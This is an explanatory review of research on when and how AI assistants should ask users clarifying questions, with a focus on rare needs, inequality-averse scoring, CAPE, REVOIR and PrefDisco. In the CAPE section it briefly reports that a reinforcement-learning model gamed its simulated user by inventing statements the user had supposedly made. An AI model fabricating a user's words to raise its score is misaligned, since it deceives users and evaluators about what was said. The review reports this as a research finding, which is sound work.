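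This is why asking nothing can be optimal when one cluster holds 90% of users. Without noise, an assistant that asks nothing gives everyone the majority's itinerary, so 90% of users score *n*, the other 10% score 0, and the average is 0.9*n*. If it asks one question, it learns the user's cluster and everyone scores *n* − 1, which is a higher average only if *n* is greater than 10. With six features, asking lowers the average from 5.4 to 5, and with 30 features, it raises the average from 27 to 29. In general, a question raises the average only if the smaller cluster's share of users multiplied by the number of features is more than 1, so a cluster of 1% would need an itinerary with more than 100 features.

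Noise usually weakens the case for asking, because the answer identifies the cluster less reliably and the cluster predicts the user less reliably. Park and colleagues find that with a 90% cluster and three or six features, silence is best at every noise level. But with 30 features and 5% noise, their formula gives an average of 25.8 for silence, 26.2 for one question and 26.3 for two. At 10% noise, silence is again slightly better.

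These averages combine very different results for the two groups. In the six-feature case without noise, if the assistant asked a question, nine users in ten would lose one point each and the tenth would gain five. The total loss is greater than the gain, so the assistant doesn't ask, and it gets everything wrong for the tenth user. With 30 features and 5% noise, the majority gets 28.5 points and the minority 1.5 if the assistant asks nothing, while both groups get 26.2 if it asks one question.

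### Giving more weight to people who do badly

Park and colleagues next replace the plain average with a standard measure from welfare economics:

$$W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, E\left[\sum_{users} U^{\,1-\gamma}\right].$$

The number γ represents how averse the developer is to inequality. At γ = 0, the measure is total utility. As γ grows, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the worst outcomes matter.

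A little aversion can be enough to justify a question. At γ = 0.5, the developer in effect averages the square roots of people's scores. In the six-feature case, asking no questions gives an average of 0.9 × √6, or 2.20, and asking one gives √5, or 2.24, so the assistant should now ask.

Aversion to inequality also changes how the assistant should guess. An assistant that maximises the plain average gives the user everything the more likely cluster wants, while an inequality-averse one hedges between the clusters. Suppose there are ten features, two equal clusters and four questions, and the assistant has the most extreme aversion. If all four answers point to the lavish cluster, it should make five of the remaining six features lavish and one thrifty. If the answers split evenly, it should make three lavish and three thrifty.

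As aversion increases, the best number of questions rises and then falls. With 25 features, equal clusters and 10% noise, it is four at γ = 2, six at γ = 5 and two at γ = 10. At first, extra questions help because they reduce the risk of putting someone in the wrong cluster and getting nearly everything wrong for them. At very high γ, the lowest possible score is what matters. That score is 0, for a user who finds every guess wrong, and questions can't raise it. Someone who answers *k* questions and then finds the other *n* − *k* features all wrong still scores 0, and if the assistant asks about everything, everyone scores 0.

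All the assistant can do is make a score of 0 less likely, and for this it wants as many guesses as possible, spread over both clusters, since a user is very unlikely to disagree with all of them. With equal clusters and an even number of features, the researchers' formulas put the chance of scoring 0 at

$$2^k\,\big(p(1-p)\big)^{n/2}$$

for any *k* up to half of *n*. Each question doubles it.

This reversal depends on a question burdening the user as much as a wrong guess, so that asking about everything leaves no one with any benefit. Few real questions are that burdensome. Tapping "step-free" is much less trouble than a ruined afternoon. When questions are easy to answer, a developer who worries about the worst-off users has good reason to make the assistant ask more.

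### Ten kinds of sushi

Park and colleagues tested a smaller penalty for asking questions, using real preferences. They used an existing dataset in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi, and counted each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked. The assistant lost 0.3 points for each question about one kind. A decision tree chose the order of the questions, and the assistant filled in the remaining kinds with the most likely values given the answers so far.

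With no aversion to inequality, the best number of questions was four. It rose to nine at an aversion of γ = 5 and to all ten at γ = 10. Asking all ten leaves every user with exactly 7 points, so, unlike in the theory, the best number doesn't fall again as aversion increases.

Asking was better than not asking only when the assistant asked at least three questions. An assistant that weighs one question at a time, as the assistants of Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do, could therefore conclude that no question was worth asking and miss the benefit of asking four. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate has this limitation.

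The exact figures for the averse cases are less reliable. Everyone in the test likes exactly two kinds, so nine answers always reveal the tenth, and an assistant that used this fact would never ask a tenth question. The researchers also kept the same guessing rule at every γ, although their own theory implies that an averse assistant should guess differently. If it asked nothing and guessed that the user disliked all ten kinds, it would be wrong exactly twice for every person, and each would score 8 instead of the 7 they get by answering ten questions. This guess is useless as advice about lunch, so the scoring is too crude to determine how many questions an assistant should ask. But as with the step-free walk, the comparison shows that a default that is not badly wrong for anyone can do better than asking many questions.

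### What the assistant has to know already

Park and colleagues concede that their assistant has better information about the population than a real one would. In the walk example, the assistant has to determine whether more or less than 1% of people need a step-free route, and rare needs are the hardest to measure. Past requests may also undercount these needs, if people who can't manage most walks have stopped asking for walks.

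Underestimating the share is a more serious mistake than overestimating it. An assistant that overestimates the share gives everyone the step-free walk, which loses at most half a point per user, even if nobody needs it. If it underestimates the share and the true figure is 10%, perhaps because a hospital has put the assistant on its website, the ordinary walk averages 5.0, while the step-free walk would have averaged 9.55. When the share is uncertain, this difference favours the step-free walk or a question.

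Overlooking a need is worse than misjudging how common it is. In the film-question tests, REVOIR worked with five guesses at a time from a language model about what the user meant. A meaning that isn't among the five has no weight in the calculation, so a question that would uncover it looks worthless. A list of five likely travellers could easily omit one who needs a bench every 200 metres. A blind rater who is shown four tables has a similar problem, because they can't vote for a list.

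The assistant also needs the −40, and votes between two walks wouldn't provide it. In the experiment with animals and diseases, Dong and colleagues set the rewards of 1 and 10 themselves. They found that the two 2025 models they tested judged their own uncertainty reasonably well when guessing animals but less well in medical diagnosis, where the stakes were higher.

Finally, all these calculations assume that users answer correctly, as Park and colleagues' model does. Suppose instead that one in ten of the people who need a step-free walk answers wrongly, perhaps because the assistant asked whether they were disabled and they think of themselves as having bad knees. If 2% of users need a step-free walk, the value of the question falls from 0.49 to 0.39. If about half of those who need one answer wrongly, the value falls to zero, and the assistant should give everyone the step-free walk whatever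 they say.

REVOIR handled a milder fault fairly well. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the simulated user reply with something like "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time, REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers, or came very close, while asking few questions. But such a reply is easier to handle than a confident wrong answer, because the assistant can tell that it has learned nothing.

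### When replying is the hard part

Park and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome for every user, but say that the burden actually depends on the person and the question. For some people, replying is most of the burden. Someone who types by selecting one letter at a time with a switch, or whose hands hurt, may need minutes to write a sentence that takes others a few seconds.

Suppose that everyone who needs the step-free walk is also a slow typist, for whom any reply costs 5 points. For other users, the costs stay as they were. At 2%, the results are:

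| What the assistant does | Average user | User who needs step-free |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walk with stated assumption, everyone affected replies | 9.85 | 4.95 |
| Asks first | 9.66 | 5.00 |
| Step-free walk, no comment | 9.51 | 10.00 |

The policies rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Stating an assumption is efficient because only the people whom the default doesn't suit have to reply, but here they are the people who find replying hardest. Smaller needs would go unmet, because someone who values a better layout at 3 points won't ask for it if asking takes 5 points of effort.

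Making it easier to reply helps more than any refinement of the formula. A button marked "step-free" under the answer might reduce the effort of replying from 5 to nearly zero. Stating the assumption would then be best for the average user and almost as good as the step-free default for those who need it. REVOIR applies this idea more generally by letting each user set a budget for how many words they are willing to read and write per message, with longer messages counting against the assistant's score. With budgets of 400 words for reading and 200 for writing, the assistant asked 5.6 questions per conversation, and with 100 and 50 it asked 1.9. A slow typist could choose a very small writing budget, but somebody has to tell them that the setting exists, and word count is only a rough measure of effort for a person who dictates or uses a switch.

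Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the person has to deal with. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that work on different tasks for one person, with separate costs for interrupting the person, for the answer and for waiting for it. An agent can be better off asking early if it has other work to do while it waits. But every question delays the others in the queue, and Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that looks at each task separately is always optimal. In simulations, their own rule, which accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other, had total costs 18–31% lower on average than three standard rules. Someone who differs from the default in many small ways is likely to have a longer queue than most, and each question waits longer if they also reply slowly.

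Dong and colleagues say that users should always be able to decline a question or go ahead without answering. Their results suggest that people for whom replying takes a lot of effort would need to use this right. In one series of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, they gradually raised the penalty for asking a question. Their method beat every hand-tuned alternative at penalties up to 0.05. At 0.10, it scored 1.38, while a simple confidence threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, which is worse than the 0 an assistant would have scored by never asking anything.

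## How can an assistant choose what to ask?

If users will tolerate only a few questions, an assistant has to pick the ones whose answers help most. Researchers have let a language model improvise its questions, trained models specifically to ask questions, and calculated the best next question from data about other people. These methods can reveal a lot about common differences in taste, but they tend to miss rare needs.

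### Letting a language model interview the user

The simplest method is to describe the task to a language model and have it interview the user. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to write something informative but easy to answer. One version wrote open questions, such as "What hobbies or activities do you enjoy in your free time". Another wrote yes/no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" A third made up examples for the user to judge, including edge cases the user might not have thought of.

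They tested these versions in a preregistered study with 388 people. Each person spent five minutes conveying what news articles they like, when they think it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses they think are valid. Everyone then judged a set of test cases (16 articles, 28 bread scenarios or 54 addresses), and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgments from what they had told it. For comparison, some people wrote a paragraph about what they wanted instead of answering questions, and some in the news task rated existing articles.

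Open questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs did for news articles and email addresses, and to about equally good predictions in the bread task. Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and usually found yes/no questions and examples less demanding. In the email task, only the made-up examples led to significantly better predictions than asking nothing. Perhaps many people can tell when a particular address looks wrong without being able to state the rules for a valid one.

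Each combination of task and method had only 20–30 participants, all English speakers in the United States, so the study can't show how well GATE works for people with rare needs. GPT-4 also chose its questions without estimating how much each answer would matter, so it would ask about screen readers only if that happened to seem like a natural question.

### Training a model to ask

Ordinary tuning can teach an assistant not to ask clarifying questions. A rater sees only one message from the assistant, not the conversation that would follow, so a question looks unfinished next to a complete answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why assistants so often assume one interpretation of an ambiguous request.

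In one proposed method, raters judge an assistant's question by the answer it leads to. Each rater replies to the question, reads the assistant's answer, and says whether it was the answer they wanted. The raters interpret the original request differently, and the method favours whichever first message, a question or a direct answer, ends up satisfying the most of them. If a question and a direct answer satisfy equally many, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

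The experiments used language models in place of the raters. They tested versions of a small Llama 3 model on 1,960 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Scores out of 100 combined the share of correct answers the model found with the share of its own answers that were correct. A version that always answered directly scored 24.8. A version that always asked a question first scored 30.9 when tuned with a standard reward model and 36.5 when tuned with the later-turn ratings.

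Models that had to decide whether to ask did less well. One based on Llama 2 asked a question 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 if it had asked equally often at random. The training evidently taught models what to ask much better than when to ask.

Breaking ties in favour of the direct answer could work against rare needs. If five people rate each request, at least one of them will have a need shared by 1% of people for only about 5% of requests. For the other 95%, a question about that need helps none of the raters, so the direct answer wins and the model learns not to ask. The experiments partly avoided this because they simulated one user for each answer that human annotators had listed. A rare interpretation therefore counted as much as a common one if an annotator had thought of it. Developers could deliberately represent rare needs, for example by adding a simulated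 screen-reader user to every panel of raters.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) train a model to ask a series of questions. They start with a complete profile of someone's taste in films. A large model sorts the profile from general to specific and writes a question for each item. The researchers then delete the items one at a time, most specific first, and train a smaller model to produce the question that would restore each one. With a new user, the trained model starts with an empty profile and fills it in by asking questions.

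The researchers let the model ask a simulated user up to ten questions, then compared the resulting profile with the original. The overlap in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 after training and 0.40 without it. The trained model usually asked about genre and decade first, then about directors and visual style, and left special effects and humour until near the end.

Asking general questions before specific ones makes sense for tastes, but it can leave an important need until last. Captions are a specific requirement, yet they determine whether a deaf viewer can follow the film, and someone who gave up after three questions might never be asked about them. This model would be unlikely to learn to ask about captions anyway, because its training profiles came from people's film ratings. The overlap score wouldn't reveal the problem either, since a profile that is right about everything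 except captions would score close to the maximum.

Other researchers have refined this kind of training. *TO-GATE* (2025) penalises ineffective questions. GPT-4 generated its data, and the paper warns that real conversations could differ. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to require no more effort than users choose to make, which could suit people who find it hard to reply.

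### Calculating the next question

Bose and colleagues take a different approach with CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), a system for new users. Before CAPE interacts with a user, it learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. A profile records which features of an answer someone cares about, such as a conversational tone or formal definitions, and how strongly they want or don't want each one.

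In one version, CAPE assumes that every user belongs to a hidden type *z*, and that each type has its own typical preferences. It starts with the share of people in each type, P(z). When the user gives answer *v* to a question, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$P(z \mid v) = \frac{P(v \mid z)\,P(z)}{\sum_{z'} P(v \mid z')\,P(z')}.$$

To choose a question, it works out how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about the type. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

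$$H(z) = -\sum_z P(z)\log_2 P(z).$$

The information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

$$IG = H(z) - \sum_v P(v)\,H(z \mid v).$$

Suppose users are equally likely to be casual or formal, so the entropy is 1 bit. If 90% of casual users and 20% of formal users want a conversational tone, a "yes" raises the probability that the user is casual from 50% to 82%, and a "no" lowers it to 11%. On average, the answer reduces the entropy to 0.60 bits, a gain of 0.40 bits. If 60% of casual users and 40% of formal users like stories, a question about stories gains only 0.03 bits. CAPE would ask about tone, update the probabilities and repeat the calculation to choose the next question.

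After five questions, CAPE predicts the user's whole profile, including features it never asked about, and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer. In one example, two simulated users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asks both whether they want a conversational tone. It then asks one, who does, about humour and the other, who doesn't, about formal definitions. Each user has three preferences, and CAPE finds them all.

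Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions, and with a system that asks nothing and assumes everyone has the population's average preferences. They used data from PrefDisco, a test of how well assistants discover preferences. CAPE's main results come from a version that uses linear regression instead of types. An answer written without any information about the user's preferences scores 0, and one written with the user's full profile scores 100.

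| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Untrained model, five questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |

CAPE beats reinforcement learning by 4 to 23 points. But an assistant that asks nothing and assumes the user has average preferences already reaches 72–82% of the fully informed score, and CAPE's five questions add only 4 to 6 points. Reinforcement learning does worse than this default in three of the four subjects. The untrained model does far worse still, although it had no data about other people's preferences. A developer who has such data could get most of the benefit by improving the default.

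Choosing the right questions also matters less than knowing which preferences go together. After five questions, CAPE had closed 24% of the remaining gap. With the same knowledge but randomly chosen questions, it closed 21%, so choosing well saved about one question per user. Without that knowledge, the score stayed close to the population average no matter how many questions the system asked.

An average gain of five points could mean five points for everyone, or 50 points for one user in ten and nothing for the rest. The second would be a much stronger reason to ask questions, but we can't tell from the averages in the table which one occurred.

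Reinforcement learning worked poorly because the model received only one score, at the end of each conversation, which didn't show which questions had helped. With 20 features to ask about and five questions, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences. In one medical task, the trained model asked eight very different users the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about. When simulated users gave fuller replies, the model also learned to cheat by making up things the user had supposedly said earlier, which the simulator accepted. The main tests therefore used simulated users who answered briefly and volunteered nothing.

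### Why information gain neglects rare needs

If a share *p* of users has some need, a truthful yes or no about it removes this much uncertainty:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Asking about a need that half of users have gives an expected information gain of 1 bit. Asking about a need that 1% have gives about 0.08 bits, because the assistant was already nearly certain that the answer would be no. A system that ranks questions by information gain would put the question about the common need far ahead. The formula doesn't include harm, so the ranking would be the same whether the rare need was for a slightly larger font or for a recipe without an ingredient that could kill the user.

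CAPE's version is even less favourable to rare needs, because it counts only what an answer reveals about the user's type or other preferences. Asking about a need shared by 1% of users can provide at most 0.08 bits of such information. If the need is unrelated to the user's other preferences, asking about it provides none, even if half of all users have it. For example, knowing that someone needs captions probably does little to predict whether they like humour or formal definitions. CAPE can instead pick the question with the most uncertain answer, which would give captions some weight, but a need shared by 1% of users would still score only 0.08 bits.

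The tests of CAPE couldn't have revealed this weakness. Bose and colleagues removed any feature that mattered to fewer than three users, so that their statistics would be valid, and then kept only the 15 most relevant features for each task. Each problem had 50 users. If 1% of people have a need, a random group of 50 would include three or more of them only about 1.4% of the time. The filter makes sense for the experiment, but it limits the results to moderately common preferences. The users were also simulated, and they never gave inconsistent answers or changed their minds.

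An assistant can also learn the same rule in training. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a method that has several language models answer a request, groups the answers by meaning and measures how varied they are. It then simulates a reply to each possible clarifying question and has the models answer again. The question that reduces the variety most goes into the training data. If every model gives a recipe with nuts, there is no variety to reduce, so a question about allergies looks useless.

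### Weighting questions by harm

One remedy is to rank questions by how much harm the answer would prevent, which is what value of information does if the scores reflect harm. Suppose someone asks for a dinner recipe, and that a wrong guess about units of measurement loses 1 point, a wrong guess about spice loses 2, and a recipe with nuts loses 100 for someone with a nut allergy. The assistant goes with the majority unless it asks:

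| Question | Share in the minority | Information gain | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric or cups? | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.5 points |
| Mild or spicy? | 30% | 0.88 bits | 0.6 points |
| Any nut allergy? | 1% | 0.08 bits | 1.0 points |

The two rankings are exactly opposite. (As with the step-free walk, the assistant should simply leave out the nuts if the recipe would be nearly as good without them.)

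Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the value of information equals the information gain when an assistant is rewarded only for being certain of what the user wants, and not for the quality of what it then does. This is why an uncertainty-only version of their system REVOIR asked more questions than the full version. It kept asking after the replies had stopped improving its answers.

Another test of REVOIR used simulated cooking tasks, in which the user had hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk" and "serve beverages first". Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the hidden ones. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, while asking about five times as many. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked.

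But the score in these tasks is the share of preferences satisfied, so the milk counts as much as the order of serving. A value-based system protects someone with a milk allergy only if its developers give milk more weight. Developers could ask people how bad each failure would be, or set large penalties for a short list of dangerous mistakes. A short list is easier to check, but it covers only the needs someone has thought of.

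### Where the probabilities come from

Weighting by harm also requires an estimate of how common each need is. CAPE gets its estimates from other people's profiles, which a new product doesn't have. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) tested in *Agentic-Priors* whether a language model could supply these estimates. They described a choice to the model, such as one between a train and a car, and asked what a new user would pay to save an hour of travel. They turned the replies into a prior (a set of starting probabilities) and updated it as the user made real choices.

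Across seven datasets, on subjects ranging from Swiss travel to beer, this prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate at predicting new users' first choices than one that assumed nothing. Most of the benefit came from the model's knowledge of the task. Adding personal details such as age and income raised accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on four. The largest rise, from 47% to 62%, was for journeys in London, where the details included whether the person had a driving licence and whether the household had a car. These facts directly limit how someone can travel, which may be why they helped more than the details in the other datasets.

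The model was also overconfident. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each number, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the system learned from real choices as quickly as it did with a fixed, wide range. In a simple statistical model with normal distributions, a range 16 times too narrow makes the first guess count as 256 times as much evidence as it should. An assistant with such a prior would be slow to learn that a user is unusual. Similarly, if it estimated that 0.05% of people have a nut allergy instead of 1%, the allergy question in the recipe example would appear to prevent an average loss of 0.05 points instead of 1 and would drop to the bottom of the list.

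The main experiments used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, so the leading assistants may judge their own uncertainty better. The researchers also tried seven other open models, some of them smaller, on three datasets. Six predicted first choices about as accurately as Qwen3-32B, and one did clearly worse.

Arcanjo and colleagues estimate that the language model's prior is about as accurate as a survey of 6 to 40 people, by a measure that penalizes confident mistakes. Surveying a few dozen users is therefore a cheap way to improve on the prior for common preferences. It helps less with rare needs, since a random survey of 40 people has a 67% chance of including nobody with a need that 1% of people have, so developers would have to seek out people with those needs.

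### One open invitation

An assistant can avoid much of this guesswork by asking something like "Is there anything that would make a recipe hard or unsafe for you to use?" It then doesn't need a list of possible needs or an estimate of how common each one is. Event organisers often put a similar question on their booking forms.

Suppose there are 30 different needs, each of which 1% of users have, and that ignoring any of them loses 20 points. A specific question about one of them would prevent an average loss of 0.2 points, less than the question about metric or cups. The invitation would prevent an average loss of 6 points if everyone answered it fully, and it would still beat the question about cups if users mentioned only one in ten of these needs. The invitation is better even when measured by information gain. If the needs are independent, a full answer provides about 2.4 bits, compared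 with 0.08 for each specific question.

However, the systems that calculate which question to ask may not include an invitation among their options. CAPE chooses from a fixed list of features, and Dong and colleagues limit their assistant to multiple-choice and yes/no questions so that it can work through every possible answer. Developers would need to add the invitation themselves, and could have the assistant make it once and save the reply.

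An invitation also leaves more of the work to the user. Li and colleagues warn that open questions can be too broad or too hard to answer, and someone who types slowly may decide that a full reply isn't worth the effort. Others may not realise that their need is relevant. In an example from Park and colleagues, someone may not respond well when asked whether an email should be polite, but can say whether it should begin with a salutation. The assistant could make its invitation similarly concrete by adding examples, such as "an allergy, a tool you can't use, or a step you can't do one-handed", but people may take these as a complete list.

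The assistant can also combine the two remedies by asking directly about the few needs where a mistake would be dangerous and inviting the user to mention any others. For instance, before suggesting a recipe with nuts, it could ask about nut allergies, then invite the user to add anything else that would make the recipe difficult.

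## How well do current assistants ask?

Assistants often answer when they would do better to ask, and telling them to ask doesn't reliably improve the answer. Most of the evidence comes from simulated users. The few experiments with real people suggest that users don't mind two or three good questions but check the answer less carefully afterwards.

### Answering instead of asking

Many requests leave out something important. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to identify what was missing from 600 random English requests in OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In more than 23% of them, missing information made a good answer difficult. One user asked for places to park "near 72nd St" without naming the city.

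The researchers then sorted GPT-4's responses by type. A direct answer ignores the missing information, a hedge lists answers for many possible circumstances, and a clarification asks up to three questions. GPT-4 hedged and asked questions somewhat more often as more information was missing, but it mostly answered directly even when a request was severely incomplete. Herlihy and colleagues call this tendency a "conversational prior". They suspect it comes partly from raters who judge one message at a time, as Zhang, Knox and Choi also argued. Raters also have to guess what the person who wrote the request wanted, and they may prefer longer answers than users do.

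To see how this affects recommendations, the researchers simulated users who wanted films that met up to four conditions but didn't mention all of them. When a user mentioned at most one condition, an assistant that first asked a few questions recommended much more suitable films than one that answered immediately. Its first message was also shorter on average than a direct answer or a hedge. Hedging produced worse recommendations than answering directly, because the hedged lists included films meant for other people.

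GPT-4 could recognise an incomplete request, but telling it to consider whether it had enough information hardly changed its behaviour. It asked far more questions when told explicitly to ask about important factors the user hadn't specified, but then it asked too many, often more than three for the vaguest requests. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) also reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

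### When asking makes the answer worse

*PREFDISCO* (2025), which supplied the data used to test CAPE, measures how well assistants do when instructed to ask. Li, Bose and colleagues took 100 problems from each of ten existing tests, on subjects from competition maths and medicine to social situations. They generated 100 imaginary people with different personalities and kinds of expertise, and matched each problem with ten of them, giving 10,000 scenarios.

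For each scenario, a language model chose which features of an answer mattered to that person, what the person wanted, and how much weight each feature had. Someone revising for a medical exam might want technical terms, and the same person in an emergency might want plain language. An answer *r* then gets the score

$$S(r) = \sum_j w_j\, g_j(r),$$

where $g_j$ is a grade from 1 to 5 for how well the answer suits the person on feature *j*, and the weights $w_j$ add up to one.

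The researchers tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in three ways. Each model answered with no information about the person, then after a conversation of up to five turns in which it could ask questions, and then with the person's full profile. A language model played the user. It answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. The main result places the second answer on a scale between the other two:

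$$100 \times \frac{S(\text{asked}) - S(\text{generic})}{S(\text{full profile}) - S(\text{generic})}.$$

If the generic answer scored 3.0 and the fully informed one 4.0, an answer that scored 3.2 after some questions would get 20, and one that scored 2.9 would get −10.

In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and subject, the result was negative, meaning the model suited people better when it asked them nothing. The average across all 210 was only about 7. Results ranged from −50, for o3 on logic puzzles, to 40, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition maths. Newer models weren't consistently better. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the oldest, had the highest average, about 23, compared with 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In CAPE's tests, which used a filtered version of this data, a default based on average preferences did far better without asking anything.

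Li and colleagues describe the 61 negative results as 29% of "personalization attempts", but each result is an average over 1,000 conversations, so the share of users who were worse off could be higher or lower than 29%. For example, if questions led to slightly better answers for 600 people and slightly worse ones for 400, the combination would probably count as a success.

One likely reason for the poor results is that the models asked only 1.4 to 1.5 questions on average. Combinations with more questions tended to score better (correlation 0.445), and the number of questions accounts for about a fifth of the variation in scores. The choice of questions also seems to matter, since each extra question was associated with about four times as much improvement for Google's models as for Anthropic's.

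However, making a model ask more questions doesn't always help. When the researchers required exactly two, four or eight questions, longer conversations raised scores on social and common-sense problems but lowered them on maths and science. They think models often "over-correct" by changing parts of an answer that were already fine. For example, a model that learns that someone likes a friendly tone might cut the worked steps they needed.

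Personalised answers were also correct less often, with accuracy falling from 65.2% for generic answers to 60.1% when the models asked questions first. Accuracy was 61.8% when the models simply received the full profile, so about two-thirds of the loss came from trying to satisfy the preferences rather than from the conversation. The loss was largest in competition maths, while accuracy on common-sense problems rose. Li and colleagues suspect that training on maths problems teaches models a few standard routes to an answer, so they do worse when a user needs a different one. Some preferences may also make a problem harder, since a solution that a beginner can follow may have to avoid calculus. A user with many requirements would probably lose the most accuracy.

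PrefDisco relied on a language model to decide which features mattered to each person, which weakens its results. When three human annotators checked 20 scenarios, the model's labels matched the majority view 61.5% of the time, while guessing would have matched it about half the time. Assistants may therefore have lost points for missing preferences that a real person in that situation wouldn't have had. The preferences also concern communication style, such as jargon or empathy, so the results are only indirect evidence about access needs.

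### Newer models

The models in PrefDisco date from 2024 and 2025. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three somewhat newer models as agents on office tasks with missing details, and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. All three came out in late 2025, so the leading models at the end of 2026 may behave differently.

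When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, respectively. This could be too late for someone with an unusual need. An agent that asks about step-free access halfway through planning a trip may already have booked the hotel.

Some models instead ask too many questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), models questioned a simulated user before starting a programming task. Their results often levelled off or got worse as they asked more, because the extra answers gave them irrelevant or unusable information. GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions on average, while a model trained to ask only relevant questions that users could answer did equally well with 3.0.

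Researchers also have to decide what counts as asking. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents with incomplete instructions, counts only explicit requests for information or permission that the task needs, so an unrelated offer of further help doesn't count. It gives any run with such a request the same model's average score with complete instructions, as an estimate of how the task would have ended if the user had replied. This can overestimate performance, because it assumes that the model asked the right question and got a full answer. For example, a travel agent that asked about the budget but not about stairs would get the same score as if it had been told that the user can't climb them.

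### How many questions people answer

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* includes a study of 76 real users, who could stop at any point. This makes it more informative than tests with simulated users, which can't show when real people lose patience. In each round, a participant described a photograph to an assistant, which then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time. When the participant had answered enough, the assistant generated an image, which was meant to match the photograph as closely as possible.

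Participants answered a median of three questions per round, and between one and five in half of the rounds. On average, they answered 4.9 questions from an untrained model and 2.8 from one trained to ask more useful questions. Yet the trained model's questions improved the match to the photograph nearly twice as much. The simulations hadn't predicted that the number of answers would depend on the model, because the simulated users stopped answering at random. Real people may stop when they think they have said enough, not just when they are tired.

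The trained model's advantage was clear when people answered three to five questions, but not when they answered only one. If this is true of other tasks, an assistant that asks only one question will gain little from training in what to ask.

The trained model asked fewer questions than the untrained one, but its conversations involved more reading and writing. It asked fewer yes/no questions, its questions were about 21 words longer, and people's replies were about 17 words longer. The average conversation was 267 words instead of 195, although rounds took less time overall, at 440 seconds instead of 534. Someone who types with a switch might well prefer five yes/no questions to three that require a written reply.

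Most people seem to find multiple-choice questions little trouble. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 180 people on everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or arranging a dinner. Half answered two questions before each recommendation, and the others got the recommendation straight away. Each question had two options and gave a benefit and a drawback of each. Only 17% of the group that answered questions agreed that this was extra effort, and the group rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10.

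The questions were also unusually good, because the researchers had generated three candidates for each decision and kept the best. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research on web search in which good clarifying questions improved people's results and poor ones hindered their searches. They didn't compare multiple-choice questions with open ones, so the format may not be why people found these questions so easy.

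Neither experiment tested a skip button. In the image study, declining a question ended the questioning, and in the other study, participants had to answer both questions. Neither experiment tested whether people prefer to get an answer first and correct it afterwards. The best evidence for that approach is still the simulated test of REVOIR.

The participants probably also found questions easier to answer than many atypical users would. Both studies recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. The image study admitted only people with normal or corrected vision. Everyone in the other experiment had completed at least 200 studies on the site, so they had a lot of practice answering questions on a screen.

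### Feeling understood

Zheng and colleagues ran an experiment mainly to see what people do after they answer an assistant's questions. Each participant considered three decisions and had a list of requirements for each. The assistant's recommendation met every requirement for one decision and broke one requirement for each of the other two. For example, participants choosing a smart lock needed it installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

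| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood their requirements (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were slightly more satisfied, but they spent less time reading and accepted flawed recommendations more often. They were especially likely to accept a mistake related to something the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of those recommendations unchanged and pointed out the mistake 23% of the time, compared with 43% and 37% when the mistake was elsewhere.

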